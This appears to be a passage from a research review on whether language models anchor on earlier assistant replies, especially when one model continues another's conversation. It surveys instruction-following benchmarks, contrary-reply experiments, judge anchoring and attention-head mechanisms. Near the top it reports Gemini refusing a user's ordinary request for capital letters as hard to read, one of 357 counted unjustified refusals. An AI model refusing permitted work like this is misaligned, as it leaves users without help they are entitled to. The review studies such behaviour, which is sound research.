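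A program that checks rules one at a time can also pass replies that should fail. When the user in the poem conversation asked for capitals, Gemini 1.5 Pro refused, saying that capitals are hard to read, but it wrote the refusal in capitals and so satisfied the rule. He et al. identified 357 unjustified refusals among 4,501 Gemini responses, and removing them improved the model's score only slightly. Someone looking for anchoring would still need to read a sample of the replies as well as count the passes.

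### Do models lose track of the rule?

The studies of forgetting are indirect evidence because they did not compare a handoff with a no-switch baseline. They tested whether a model keeps following a user's rules over many turns, usually with the model's own earlier replies in the conversation.

In *MMMT-IF*, Epstein, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested three models of that period in conversations of up to 20 turns about sets of images. During the conversations they introduced as many as six lasting rules, such as starting every sentence with the letter S. On average, the models followed 81% of the rules at the first turn and 64% at the twentieth. Human annotators followed 94%.

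The researchers then repeated all the rules at the end of the input, while leaving them in their original places too. Compliance rose by 22.3 points on average:

| Model | Rules in their original places | Rules also repeated at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.3% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 85.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.1% | 97.4% |

Sonnet could evidently follow nearly all the rules in a long conversation, so a lack of ability does not explain most of its failures. Epstein and colleagues conclude that the models had trouble retrieving rules scattered through the conversation. This is the most likely explanation, but they did not vary the earlier replies, so the reminder may also have helped the models override bad examples in those replies. Gemini still broke about a quarter of the rules after the reminder, and those failures could come from anchoring or from a lack of ability.

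In the same study, Epstein and colleagues asked for four replies at each turn, and GPT-4o and Gemini followed every rule in all four only 11% of the time. A company that replays one old conversation through a new model and sees a failure therefore learns very little from that single attempt. Sato (2026), in *Repair as Representational Work*, summarises related work by Laban and colleagues, who found an average drop of 39% in performance when a task's instructions arrived over several turns. They attributed only a minor part of the drop to lower aptitude and more to greater unreliability. A model can thus do worse in a long conversation while keeping most of its ability to do the task.

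Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, tested eleven models, most of them freely available, in longer conversations of 50 turns each. They took 1,446 rules from real chats, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and added them to simulated conversations in which a user with a particular job and interests asks for help through the day. Another language model judged whether each reply followed every rule in force at that turn.

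Average accuracy fell by 26% between the first and last turns when the user gave one rule at the start, by 38% when the user gave three rules at the start, and by 63% when the user gave one rule at the start and added two more later. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model, accuracy still fell by 25% with three rules at the start and by 40% when two of the three were added later.

Part of this could be because some rules were missing from the model's input. When a conversation was too long for a model to process, Canaverde and colleagues kept only the recent part, which could cut out a rule from the first turn. But accuracy also fell by 27% in conversations where the user added or replaced rules at random, even though every rule in force there had appeared within the previous 15 turns.

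When the user replaced the old rule with a new one every five or ten turns, average accuracy returned to about its first-turn level at each replacement, even at turn 41. A long conversation therefore doesn't by itself make a model unable to follow a rule.

This recovery is also evidence against a strong form of anchoring. At turn 41 the model has 40 earlier replies in its context, none written to follow the new rule. If those replies easily outweighed an explicit instruction, the model should have failed immediately. Instead it complied at first, and its accuracy then fell faster than it had after the first turn. The old replies may matter more as the instruction gets further back in the conversation, but forgetting the instruction would also cause a decline, and Canaverde and colleagues didn't test which it was.

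Canaverde and colleagues' comparison of three rules given together with three rules given over time is similarly ambiguous. Once all three rules applied, accuracy was lower in the conversations where they had been added over time. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that the models had difficulty retaining the earlier rules or combining them with the new ones. Anchoring would produce the same difference, because many of the earlier replies in those conversations follow only one or two rules, while every earlier reply is an attempt to follow all three when the rules are given together at the start.

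Measuring how often a model still obeys a rule that the user has withdrawn or replaced could help separate forgetting from anchoring. *StateWise* (2026) calls this relapse. If a user first asks for no commas and later lifts the ban, a model that has forgotten the ban should return to its normal use of commas, while an anchored model should keep avoiding them because its earlier replies contain none.

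Some replies satisfy an old rule by accident, so *StateWise* counts only the kinds of rule that the model satisfies at most 10% of the time without being asked. It also leaves out cases where obeying the new rule means obeying the old one, such as when a user tightens a limit of 100 words to 50. A relapse still doesn't prove anchoring, because a model that applies the original rule but fails to take account of the message lifting it would behave in the same way. Editing the old replies so that they no longer follow the rule would distinguish the two explanations.

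Newer models can keep a rule through a short conversation, at least in a simple case. In July 2026, Sato tested whether an unrelated request would make Claude Sonnet 5 and ChatGPT 5.5 drop an earlier rule about money. Sato first asked for a small shopping-cart program, then told the models to store all money as whole numbers of the smallest unit, such as cents, and banned decimal types. Next, Sato asked for a function that returns the three most expensive items, and finally for the complete program.

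Sato ran 20 trials, of which 15 could be judged, and the model kept the rule in all 15. In ten more trials, the third message was a request to reorganise the whole program, and the model kept the rule in all eight that could be judged. With so few trials, even if they were independent, the first result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 18% and the second with one of up to 31%. The test also covered only one rule, which was given in its own message.

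The experiment also can't distinguish memory from anchoring. When the model received the unrelated request, its previous reply already stored money in whole cents, so a model that merely continued the existing code would have kept the rule too. In one excluded trial, however, ChatGPT first used the forbidden decimal type, then switched to whole cents in its next reply without a reminder, so it didn't merely continue its earlier code. Sato rightly draws no conclusion from a single case.

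### Are there simply too many rules?

Multi-IF adds rules as it adds turns, so either could cause a falling score. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varies the two separately. The part of its test that a program can score has 1,245 conversations, each with four to ten user turns and one to three rules. The rules are awkward, such as putting a keyword at an exact position. Only the last reply is scored, and it has to satisfy every rule.

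The best of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of the conversations. The average pass rate fell from 33.4% with one rule to 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three, a drop of about two-fifths with each added rule. Yet the share of individual rules that models followed stayed between 33% and 40%. Pass rates fell because there were more rules to break, not because each rule became harder to follow.

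Conversation length had no detectable effect on rule-following. Models followed a rule from the first turn as often as one stated just before the last reply, and they did no worse after ten turns than after four. The longer decline in the SEQUOR conversations may begin later, or it may depend on the weaker models in that test. For a handoff in a three-turn conversation, this result makes it less plausible that the model forgets a rule because it was given too many turns earlier. The result also confirms that the number of rules matters a great deal, but that number is the same in the handoff and the no-switch baseline.

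Some models are clearly capable of following accumulating rules over three turns. In *CAPITU*, Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 three-turn conversations about Brazilian literature, with accumulating rules that a program can check. The share of conversations that passed ranged from 60% to 96% across models. These scores aren't directly comparable with Multi-IF's because the rules and prompts differ.

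More reasoning before the answer also helped in the test by Xu and colleagues, raising the pass rate of the freely available Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6%. Moving from the 4-billion-parameter version to the 27-billion one added only about seven points. The effect of reasoning matters for the handoff experiment, which used low reasoning settings. Comparing the benefit of extra reasoning after bad early replies with its benefit after good ones would show whether it counteracts anchoring or just improves every answer.

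Nearly every result in Xu and colleagues' test comes from a handoff, in which one model continues a conversation another wrote, though they did not set out to study handoffs. GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the earlier assistant replies, and the 14 models continued from them. The researchers kept a conversation only if at least one of eight attempts at the final reply satisfied every rule. For the program-checked conversations, this filter did not cover the earlier replies, so some of those may break the user's rules.

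Opus 4.6 came first on the other part of the test, in which it had written all the earlier replies itself and a language model judged matters such as tone. Continuing its own text may have helped, but its lead could also have come from the filter, which kept only conversations that Opus could complete, or from the judging, since Opus was one of the three judges and usually the most lenient. To measure the switch effect, Xu and colleagues would need to let each model write its own earlier replies to the same user messages and score the last reply again.

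## How much does a demonstrated pattern weigh against an explicit instruction?

Xu and colleagues had models continue conversations in which the earlier replies came from models trying to obey the user. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) instead used conversations in which every earlier reply broke the user's instruction in the same way, and counted how many such replies it took before a model copied them rather than obeying the instruction.

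They did not compare each model with its own no-switch baseline, so their evidence about handoffs is indirect. But they knew exactly what the user had asked for and what the earlier replies did instead, so they could see whether a model had copied the replies, which the pass rates in the handoff experiment can't show.

### One trial, step by step

One trial opens with a standard system message, "You are a helpful assistant." The user tells the assistant to answer every question by translating it into Russian, and then asks who wrote *Anna Karenina*. In place of the tested model's own reply, the researchers insert a French translation of the question: "Qui a écrit 'Anna Karénine' ?"

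The user doesn't object, asks for the chemical symbol for oxygen, and gets another French translation. After 43 French replies, the user asks how many teeth an adult human has, and the model writes a reply of its own. A language-detection program scores that reply 1 if it is in Russian and 0 if it is in French. NousResearch's Hermes-4 70B wrote "Combien de dents un adulte humain a-t-il ?" and scored 0.

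The instruction-following rate is the share of trials that score 1. Camassa and Shiller measured it for 13 models, each tested on the same 13 instructions. For each model and instruction, they used twelve conversation lengths, between 1 and 50 contrary replies, and 35 sets of questions at each length, for about 71,000 trials in total.

Eight of the instructions set a full task. In some, the user asks for Russian but the replies are in French, or asks for JavaScript but the replies are in Python. In the rest of the eight, the user asks for a casual persona but the replies are formal, or asks for answers that mention liking helpfulness but the replies mention disliking it. Each pair also ran in reverse, so a preference for Python would make the instruction easier to follow in one direction and harder in the other.

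The other five instructions require a fixed phrase in reply to every question. In the simplest, the user asks for "USA" every time, but the earlier replies are all "EU".

Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not among the 13 models, wrote the earlier replies for the full tasks in advance. Every full-task trial is therefore a handoff from Haiku, but an unusual one, because the researchers deliberately had Haiku do the wrong thing.

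### Results for 13 models

In this table, "half" is the smallest number of contrary replies at which the model obeyed the instruction in 50% of trials or fewer.

| Model | Fixed phrase: average | Fixed phrase: half | Full task: average | Full task: half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
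| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 26% | 3 | 32% | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 2 | 22% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 2 | 42% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B, no reasoning | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |
| Average | 27% | | 43% | |

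With fixed phrases, four models followed the instruction half the time or less after a single contrary reply, and nine did by the third. (Camassa and Shiller write that six models were still above half after three replies, but their table shows only four.) The average of 27% overstates how often the typical model obeyed, because the two Llamas raise it. The median model, OLMo, obeyed 11% of the time.

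The averages also depend on which lengths the researchers chose. Half of their twelve lengths are eight replies or fewer, where models still obey fairly often, so evenly spaced lengths would have given lower averages. The number of replies it takes for obedience to fall to half is easier to interpret.

Eleven of the 13 models did better on full tasks than on fixed phrases, and GPT-5.2 improved the most. The two exceptions were Llama models. Llama 3.3 still wrote the right phrase 95% of the time after 50 contrary replies, but it completed full tasks correctly only half the time after 22. Camassa and Shiller have no firm explanation for the Llamas' performance, but they suggest that Meta may have put more emphasis on obeying system prompts in training, or that the chat template or training data may have helped.

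The researchers used temperature 0, as Khraishi and colleagues did, but also tested six models at temperature 1. The average fell by only five points, and the models ranked in nearly the same order. Sonnet changed the most, from 41% to 26%.

### Copying or forgetting?

Each added contrary reply gives the model another example to copy and also moves the instruction further back in the conversation. Camassa and Shiller did not run a control using conversations of the same length whose earlier replies obey the instruction or have nothing to do with it. Some of the decline could therefore come from the instruction being further back rather than from the added examples.

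But forgetting can't easily explain what the models wrote. A model that had lost track of the Russian instruction would more likely say that adults have 32 teeth in English than in French. A model also wouldn't answer "EU" to a question about an author or a chemical element unless the earlier replies had said it. At most, forgetting the instruction leaves the model with only the examples to follow.

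The speed of the collapse is also evidence against forgetting as the cause. Xu and colleagues detected no harm from distance over as many as ten turns. Here, most models were writing the wrong phrase after three turns of a few words each. The two studies used different models and rules, but distance alone is unlikely to do so much damage so early.

Llama 3.1 obeyed the full-task instructions in every trial after one contrary reply and in almost none after 50. The tasks were the same throughout, so the model was evidently able to do them. This result fits the definition of anchoring better than anything in the handoff experiment does.

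The order of the instruction and the pattern probably matters a great deal. In these trials, the instruction comes first and all the contrary replies follow. By contrast, the models tested by Canaverde and colleagues recovered when a new rule came after 40 earlier replies. Models may therefore follow an instruction that comes after a long pattern but abandon one that comes before a short pattern.

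In a handoff, the user's older rules are at a disadvantage. In the cast-iron pan conversation, the ban on commas comes before both replies that break it, while the request for a closing sentence comes after them. A suffix model that used commas but got the closing sentence right would be consistent with this.

A Multi-IF conversation has only two earlier replies at the handoff. After two contrary replies, 11 of the 13 models still obeyed the full-task instructions more than half the time. Two bad replies would not usually be enough to override one simple instruction, but Multi-IF applies several rules at once, and a conversation fails if the model breaks any of them.

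Two of the models took part in both experiments. Gemini 2.5 Flash's compliance fell to half after two contrary replies on full tasks, and its Multi-IF pass rate changed by an average of 6.6 points when it continued other models' conversations. GPT-5.2 lasted for 43 replies, and its pass rate hardly changed after a handoff. This is what we would expect if both experiments measured the same susceptibility. But the comparison covers only two models, and Gemini's gain may partly reflect a baseline that was low by chance.

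### Why full tasks were easier to defend

A fixed phrase differs from a full task in at least two ways. The model can ignore the question when it only has to write "USA", but it has to read the question to translate it. The fixed phrase also makes every reply identical, while translations vary from turn to turn. Camassa and Shiller tested two more kinds of instruction on three models to separate these explanations.

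In the first task, the model has to read each question and classify it as "science" or "humanities", replying with only that word, while the earlier replies all say "economics". In the second, the model has to ignore the question and write one to three sentences about a random animal, while the earlier replies are about geography, or the reverse. The output in the second task is more varied.

| Instruction | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
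|---|---|---|---|
| "USA" against "EU" | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| Classify the question | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Animals, against geography | 40% | 94% | 73% |
| Geography, against animals | 42% | 79% | 51% |
| Average of the eight full tasks | 38% | 57% | 70% |

For Gemma and GPT-5.2, reading the question helped only a little, and both fell to half within three contrary replies. Writing varied sentences helped them at least as much as a full task did. Camassa and Shiller conclude that varied output is the main source of resistance. They suggest identical short replies trigger the model's low-level copying circuits most strongly.

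Llama 3.3's results contradict this. It followed the instruction almost perfectly when the output was one word, but much less often (51% and 73%) when the output was varied. The researchers set it aside as too close to the maximum to show a difference, but those two rates are far below the maximum. The conclusion therefore holds for two models out of three.

Besides being more varied, the sentences about animals are longer than "USA" and read more like something an assistant would normally write. A cleaner test would keep the length fixed. For example, the earlier replies could name a different European country each time the user asked for an Asian one, or they could repeat one long paragraph word for word.

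If variety protects a model, ordinary conversations should be safer than the fixed-phrase figures suggest, because real replies are rarely identical. The exceptions would be parts of a reply that repeat exactly, such as an opening tag or a one-word verdict. This is an inference from the follow-up results, since the researchers did not mix fixed and varied parts in one reply.

### Ability is a poor guide to resistance

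Writing "USA" takes almost no skill, so the failures on fixed phrases can't mean the task was too hard. More capable models might still be better at noticing the conflict and siding with the user. To check, Camassa and Shiller compared each model's average with its scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and IFBench, a test of following precise instructions.

On fixed phrases, neither GPQA nor IFBench scores correlated significantly with resistance, and every p-value was above 0.28. On full tasks, the correlation was 0.35 for GPQA (p = 0.24) and 0.55 for IFBench (p = 0.052).

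With only 13 models, a correlation has to be slightly above 0.55 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The IFBench correlation is just below that threshold, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to about 0.85. So skill at following instructions may matter a lot on full tasks, or hardly at all. For the same reason, a moderate correlation could easily have gone undetected in the fixed-phrase results.

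Comparisons within a model family are more informative. On fixed phrases, the larger Gemma obeyed the instruction 8% of the time and the smaller one 26%, while Qwen3 235B obeyed it 1% of the time and Qwen3 30B 4%. On full tasks, the larger Gemma did slightly better than the smaller one, but the larger Qwen still did worse. It is therefore not safe to assume that a larger model will be better at following an instruction that conflicts with an earlier pattern.

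### Reasoning, and what went wrong with it

Two models also ran with private reasoning before the answer. Hermes rose from 2% to 68% on fixed phrases and from 4% to 60% on full tasks. GPT-5.2, with a medium reasoning budget, reached 64% on fixed phrases and 92% on full tasks, where it never fell to half.

Reasoning raised GPT-5.2's fixed-phrase average, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Without reasoning, the average is 10% in the main results and 17% in the comparison with reasoning. The two confidence intervals overlap, so these could be two runs of the same test, but Camassa and Shiller don't explain the difference. With reasoning, the average is 53% in the temperature check and 65% in the text. Even the least favourable pair, 17% and 53%, gives a gain of 36 percentage points.

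Hermes's reasoning text shows how a model can reason about the conflict and still copy the earlier replies. In the trial about teeth, Hermes wrote that the user had asked for Russian but every reply was in French. After going back and forth, it concluded that the user had probably meant French all along. In another trial, the user had asked for "I hate being helpful", but the earlier replies all said "I love being helpful". Hermes concluded that the assistant must be programmed to avoid negative statements, and wrote the positive sentence again.

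In a third trial, Hermes concluded that the earlier "EU" replies were a mistake and that it should write "USA", but it still wrote "EU". Only this trial shows copying despite the model's own conclusion. The first is closer to a bad guess about what the user wants, though perhaps an understandable one, since a real user who had asked for Russian would not normally accept 43 French replies without complaint.

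That silence is the most artificial part of the experiment. Camassa and Shiller acknowledge that the setting is controlled but artificial, and that models depart from instructions more naturally in real use. A handoff after two slightly faulty replies gives the new model much less reason to think the user has changed their mind.

Telling the model that the replies are not genuine is one way to remove that reason. In a smaller test at temperature 1, the instruction included a warning that the researchers would hardcode the assistant's outputs for a while, and a request to take care once this stopped. With these additions, five of six models obeyed the "USA" instruction more often. Gemma-3 12B rose from 14% to 54%, and Gemma-3 27B from 8% to 35%.

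Llama 3.3 went the other way, falling from 100% to 52%. The researchers attributed this to noise, since they ran only 15 trials at each length. But a drop from 15 successes to 8 would be very unlikely by chance even at a single length, and these percentages are averages over several. Because of Llama, the average gain across the six models was only eight points, with a confidence interval from −25 to +41. The warning also names the competing answer, which may have made that answer more likely, but the test can't show whether it did.

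### How training changed resistance

OLMo's developers publish the model at several stages of training, so researchers can see where resistance comes from. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate good answers. The second, direct preference optimisation, trains it to favour the better of two answers. The third uses reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

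After the first stage of training, OLMo followed both kinds of instruction 4% of the time on average. The second stage, preference training, raised the average to 11% on fixed phrases and 22% on full tasks, and the third added nothing. Most of the gain came early in conversations. After a single contrary reply, compliance on full tasks was 94%, up from 30% before preference training, and compliance on fixed phrases was 85%, up from 43%. By the sixteenth reply, compliance on fixed phrases was zero for all three versions.

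Every trial Camassa and Shiller ran included contrary replies, so they can't say how well the first-stage model obeyed these instructions without them. Part of the improvement may come from the model getting better at following instructions in general rather than at resisting examples.

### Instructions that a model agrees with

Models also obeyed more often when the instruction matched values or beliefs they had learned in training. They obeyed in 32% of trials when the phrase was "I love being helpful" and in 18% when it was "I hate being helpful". The rates were 33% for "The earth is round" and 23% for "The earth is flat".

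Much of the gap in compliance between agreeable and disagreeable instructions comes from Claude Opus 4.6, which obeyed the agreeable ones 87% of the time and the disagreeable ones 6% of the time. The average gap on fixed phrases is 12 points across the 13 models and about six without Opus.

Camassa and Shiller read the gap as a sign that a model's values affect how firmly it follows instructions. A simpler reading is that Opus prefers writing "I love being helpful" to writing "I hate being helpful". That preference supports the instruction when the user asks for the first sentence and the contrary replies all give the second, and it supports the pattern when the researchers swap the two. On "USA" against "EU", where Opus presumably has no preference, its rate works out at about 60%. The experiment also had no trial without contrary replies, so it is unclear whether Opus would have agreed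 to write "I hate being helpful" even without them.

The full tasks don't show a consistent effect either. GPT-5.2 was 48 points more likely to obey when the user wanted it to say it liked helpfulness, while Kimi K2 was 51 points less likely. The gap for Opus was one point.

### Can models predict what they will do?

In another version of the fixed-phrase trials, the user asks the model just before the last question to predict whether it will follow the instruction or the pattern. The predictions were right 83.5% of the time on average, but always predicting the pattern would have been right about 73% of the time, since models followed the instruction in only 26.8% of these trials.

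Several models predicted their own behaviour with close to 100% accuracy because they nearly always copied the pattern and nearly always predicted that they would. Llama 3.3 also usually predicted copying, but most of its predictions were wrong: it predicted obeying the instruction in 14% of trials and obeyed in 93%. Opus was the most impressive, with 82% of its predictions correct even though its behaviour varied, obeying in 58% of trials and copying in the rest.

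Asking for the prediction also changed some models' behaviour. Sonnet's instruction-following rate dropped from 41% to 14%, while GPT-5.2's rose from 10% to 33%. The question reminds the model of the instruction, which may have helped GPT-5.2. But it also lets the model state that it will copy the pattern, as Sonnet did 95% of the time. A company would learn more about how a new model handles an old conversation by running the model on that conversation than by asking for a prediction.

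### When the earlier replies are verdicts

Many companies use language models as judges, to approve code or screen comments, and often put many items through one conversation because it is cheaper. The earlier verdicts in such a conversation can form a pattern even if no reply has broken an instruction. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a run of "no" verdicts makes a model more likely to say "no" to the next item.

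In the test, 12 models answered a yes-or-no question about each of 63 items: whether some code is ready for use, a comment is appropriate, or a meal is healthy. Each model judged each item ten times in a fresh conversation and ten times after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier verdicts. Temkit wrote these earlier verdicts into the conversation and made them 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.

The history clearly affected the model's verdicts. The most common verdict changed in 15.3% of the comparisons. Some of these changes would also occur if the model judged the item again, but most items got the same verdict all ten times in a fresh conversation, so chance can't account for many of them.

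The direction of the change is a problem. Temkit concludes that models drift towards the prevailing verdict, and that negative histories pull harder. But the score measures movement *towards* the prevailing verdict, and its average after mostly "no" histories is negative. Converted into the chance of a "yes", the results are:

| Earlier verdicts | Change in the chance of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | +11.3 points |
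| Evenly split | +10.1 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +5.3 points |

On this reading, every kind of history made the models more lenient, and a run of "yes" verdicts had the smallest effect. The individual cases fit this reading. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected a comment that began "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard" all ten times in a fresh conversation, but approved it all ten times after a history of mostly rejections. In a separate measurement on code, the same model's probability of starting with "yes" rose above its 13% baseline after both kinds of history.

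If models were copying earlier verdicts, a history of "no" verdicts should have produced more "no" verdicts. The effect also barely changed between 5 and 50 earlier verdicts, whereas copying in the trials by Camassa and Shiller grew steeply with the number of examples. These results are evidence that earlier judgments can affect later ones, but not that models anchor on them.

The shift seems to depend on whether the conversation already contains any judgments. When Temkit replaced an evenly split history with 50 plain factual questions and answers, the shift shrank from 30 points to 5 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 for Llama 3.2 3B. This check covered only two models and one kind of item.

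The anchoring effect is clearer when the judge sees an earlier score for the same text. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to rate 20 short texts from 0 to 5. One version of the prompt said the text was a revision and gave a "prior score", which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings with this prompt. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's fell by 0.7 points on average, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points.

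The effect hardly depended on how low the earlier score was, at least in the models that Kapetanovic and colleagues examined closely. The judges may therefore have reacted more to being told that the text had failed before than to the score itself. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the added information reduced the effect, though the researchers tried these remedies on only one model and task.

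This is closer to anchoring as psychologists study it than to a model keeping the format of earlier turns. A judge who doesn't know that a prior score is random has some reason to treat it as evidence of the text's quality, but fifty replies of "EU" give a model no such evidence about the next question.

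## Why does a model continue the pattern it finds?

At least four explanations are possible. The earlier text may trigger circuits that copy it. The model may treat the earlier replies as worked examples, or as evidence about what kind of assistant is speaking. Or something in the prompt may mark the earlier text as behaviour to continue. None of the studies behind these explanations examined a handoff between two models, so all the evidence in this section is indirect.

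### Circuits that copy tokens

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, it holds a vector (a long list of numbers) for every token. Components called attention heads carry information from the vectors of earlier tokens to those of later ones. A head's attention weights determine how much information it takes from each earlier token.

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, use the bird name "waxwing" as an example, which a model may read as three tokens: "w", "ax" and "wing". Suppose the name has appeared once and the text has just reached another "w":

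1. In an earlier layer, the model has already added to each token's vector a record of the token before it. The vector for "ax" therefore records that "w" came first.
2. The induction head looks for an earlier vector whose record matches the current token, "w", and finds "ax".
3. The head makes "ax" more likely to come next.
4. Once the model has written "ax", the same steps lead to "wing".

Induction heads could explain how a tag carries over from one reply to the next. If all the earlier replies began with a tag, then the tag followed every earlier copy of the marker that opens an assistant turn, and an induction head would make the tag likely to follow the newest marker too.

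It could also explain some of the commas in the cast-iron pan conversation. The second reply there began "Rinse it hot, dry it on the stove". If the third reply also begins "Rinse it hot", the model may copy the comma that followed "hot" last time. It would then break the rule by reusing the advice, without having picked up a general habit of using commas.

Models can also copy meanings. Feucht and colleagues identified a separate set of heads, which they call concept induction heads, that carry a whole word at once. They then disabled each set in four models by replacing the heads' outputs with averages. Without the concept heads, the models got much worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but could still copy text exactly. Without the token-copying heads, they lost the ability to copy nonsense but could still translate. (The results for one of the four, Pythia-6.9B,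 were less clear.)

Feucht and colleagues disabled 32 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7B, choosing ones that copy tokens. When they then asked the model to copy a sentence, it wrote a paraphrase. The same treatment made Llama-3-8B turn a four-line Python loop into a single line that did the same job. The layout changed even though the meaning was preserved, which suggests that exact formatting depends on the token-copying heads. These are single examples, though, and they did not test chat replies.

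### Vectors that carry a task

A model that answers a new question in French after a series of French replies must have picked up the task of replying in French, because most of the words it needs have not appeared yet and so can't be copied.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. They call it a function vector. To find the one for antonyms, they did the following:

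1. They ran the model on many prompts that each listed words with their opposites, and recorded every head's average output.
2. They shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrated a task.
3. They put the recorded average back into one head at a time and measured how much likelier the correct antonym became.
4. They selected the heads with the largest effects across many tasks and added up their average outputs.

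In symbols, the function vector for a task *t* is

*v*(*t*) = Σ *ā*(*h*, *t*), summed over the selected heads *h*

where *ā*(*h*, *t*) is the average output of head *h* on prompts that demonstrate the task. For GPT-J, a model with 448 heads, ten heads were enough.

Todd and colleagues then added the vector to the model's internal state on prompts that contained no examples. Averaged over six tasks, including translation into French and capitalising a word, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for the larger Llama 2 70B. These figures cover only the questions each model could answer when given examples. The antonym vector also worked in the middle of ordinary sentences that looked nothing like the original list.

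A function vector could plausibly carry a reply's language or its use of capitals, because the tasks that Todd and colleagues tested are close to these. It is less clear whether one could carry a length limit, or the habit of ignoring a rule the user gave two turns ago, because all their tasks were simple and most answers were one word.

### Which circuit matters more?

Researchers have often credited induction heads with all of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested this in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. They gave each model ten examples of a task and a new question, then disabled one type of head at a time.

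Disabling the heads that produce function vectors greatly reduced accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, as long as the strongest function-vector heads stayed on.

Yin and Steinhardt say their results differ from earlier work mainly because the earlier researchers measured something else. Those researchers measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which isn't the same as learning a task from examples. Induction heads did matter more on that measure in all but the smallest models.

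The two circuits are related. Many function-vector heads behaved like induction heads early in training, but no heads changed in the other direction. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that may link the two circuits. These heads perform induction over abstract variables instead of literal tokens, and their output also works as a function vector.

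This suggests that induction heads are the more likely cause of anchoring to exact strings, such as an opening tag or the "EU" that models repeated in the fixed-phrase trials, while function vectors are the more likely cause when replies share a property but differ in wording. Camassa and Shiller suggest that function vectors may be one reason varied replies resisted the pattern better, but they did not examine the internals of the models they tested.

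### Earlier replies as worked examples

Developers often put a few good examples in a prompt because models imitate them well. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* that models also wrongly treat their own earlier replies as examples to imitate, however bad those replies were. They call this conversational inertia.

The researchers studied agents, which are models that repeatedly choose an action and then see the result. The tasks came from eight environments, including a maze, an online shop and the game 2048. The researchers found a diagonal pattern in the attention weights. The tenth token of a new reply, for example, drew heavily on the tokens around the tenth position in earlier replies.

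To measure this, Wan and colleagues averaged the attention weights of all the heads in the model's last layer, then added up the attention from each new token to tokens at the same position in earlier replies, give or take five tokens. As the conversation grew, more attention went to the earlier replies, while the share going to the environment's messages stayed about the same.

They also compared four ways of handling the history. An agent could see all of it or only the last six rounds. With periodic clearing, the history grew to twelve rounds, and the software then deleted all but the latest one. The fourth method did the same but also kept a written summary of what it had deleted. These are the average scores over the eight environments:

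| History the agent sees | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 54.4 | 48.3 | 64.6 |
| Last six rounds | 64.9 | 58.6 | 66.0 |
| Periodic clearing | 68.9 | 59.2 | 71.1 |
| Periodic clearing with a summary | 68.8 | 57.9 | 67.5 |

Qwen and Llama scored about ten points lower with the full history than with the last six rounds. Periodic clearing gave the agent about as much history on average as the six-round window, yet it raised Qwen's score by another four points and GPT-4o-mini's by five, while Llama hardly gained. Adding summaries didn't help beyond clearing alone, so Wan and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit people attribute to summarising comes from removing the old replies.

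A full history isn't always worse. With it, GPT-4o-mini scored only 1.4 points lower on average than with the six-round window, and it scored higher on household tasks (62.0 against 52.5) and online shopping (45.5 against 37.8). Wan and colleagues acknowledge that clearing can delete information the agent needs later.

### Training a model to act as if it had seen less

Wan and colleagues also trained the two open models to resist the pattern, using a method they call context preference learning. It assumes that an action chosen with a long history in view shows more inertia than one chosen in the same situation with a short history. This gives pairs of better and worse actions without anyone having to judge them:

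1. At each step, the model chooses one action after seeing the full history and another after seeing only the last six rounds.
2. The software carries out the full-history action, so the conversation keeps drifting into the kind of history that causes trouble.
3. If the two actions differ, and the agent has already taken at least 20 steps, the researchers save the pair.
4. Direct preference optimisation then trains the model to favour the short-history action.

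For each pair, training minimises

−log σ( β log [π(*a*ₛ | *C*ₛ) / π₀(*a*ₛ | *C*ₛ)] − β log [π(*a*ₗ | *C*ₛ) / π₀(*a*ₗ | *C*ₛ)] )

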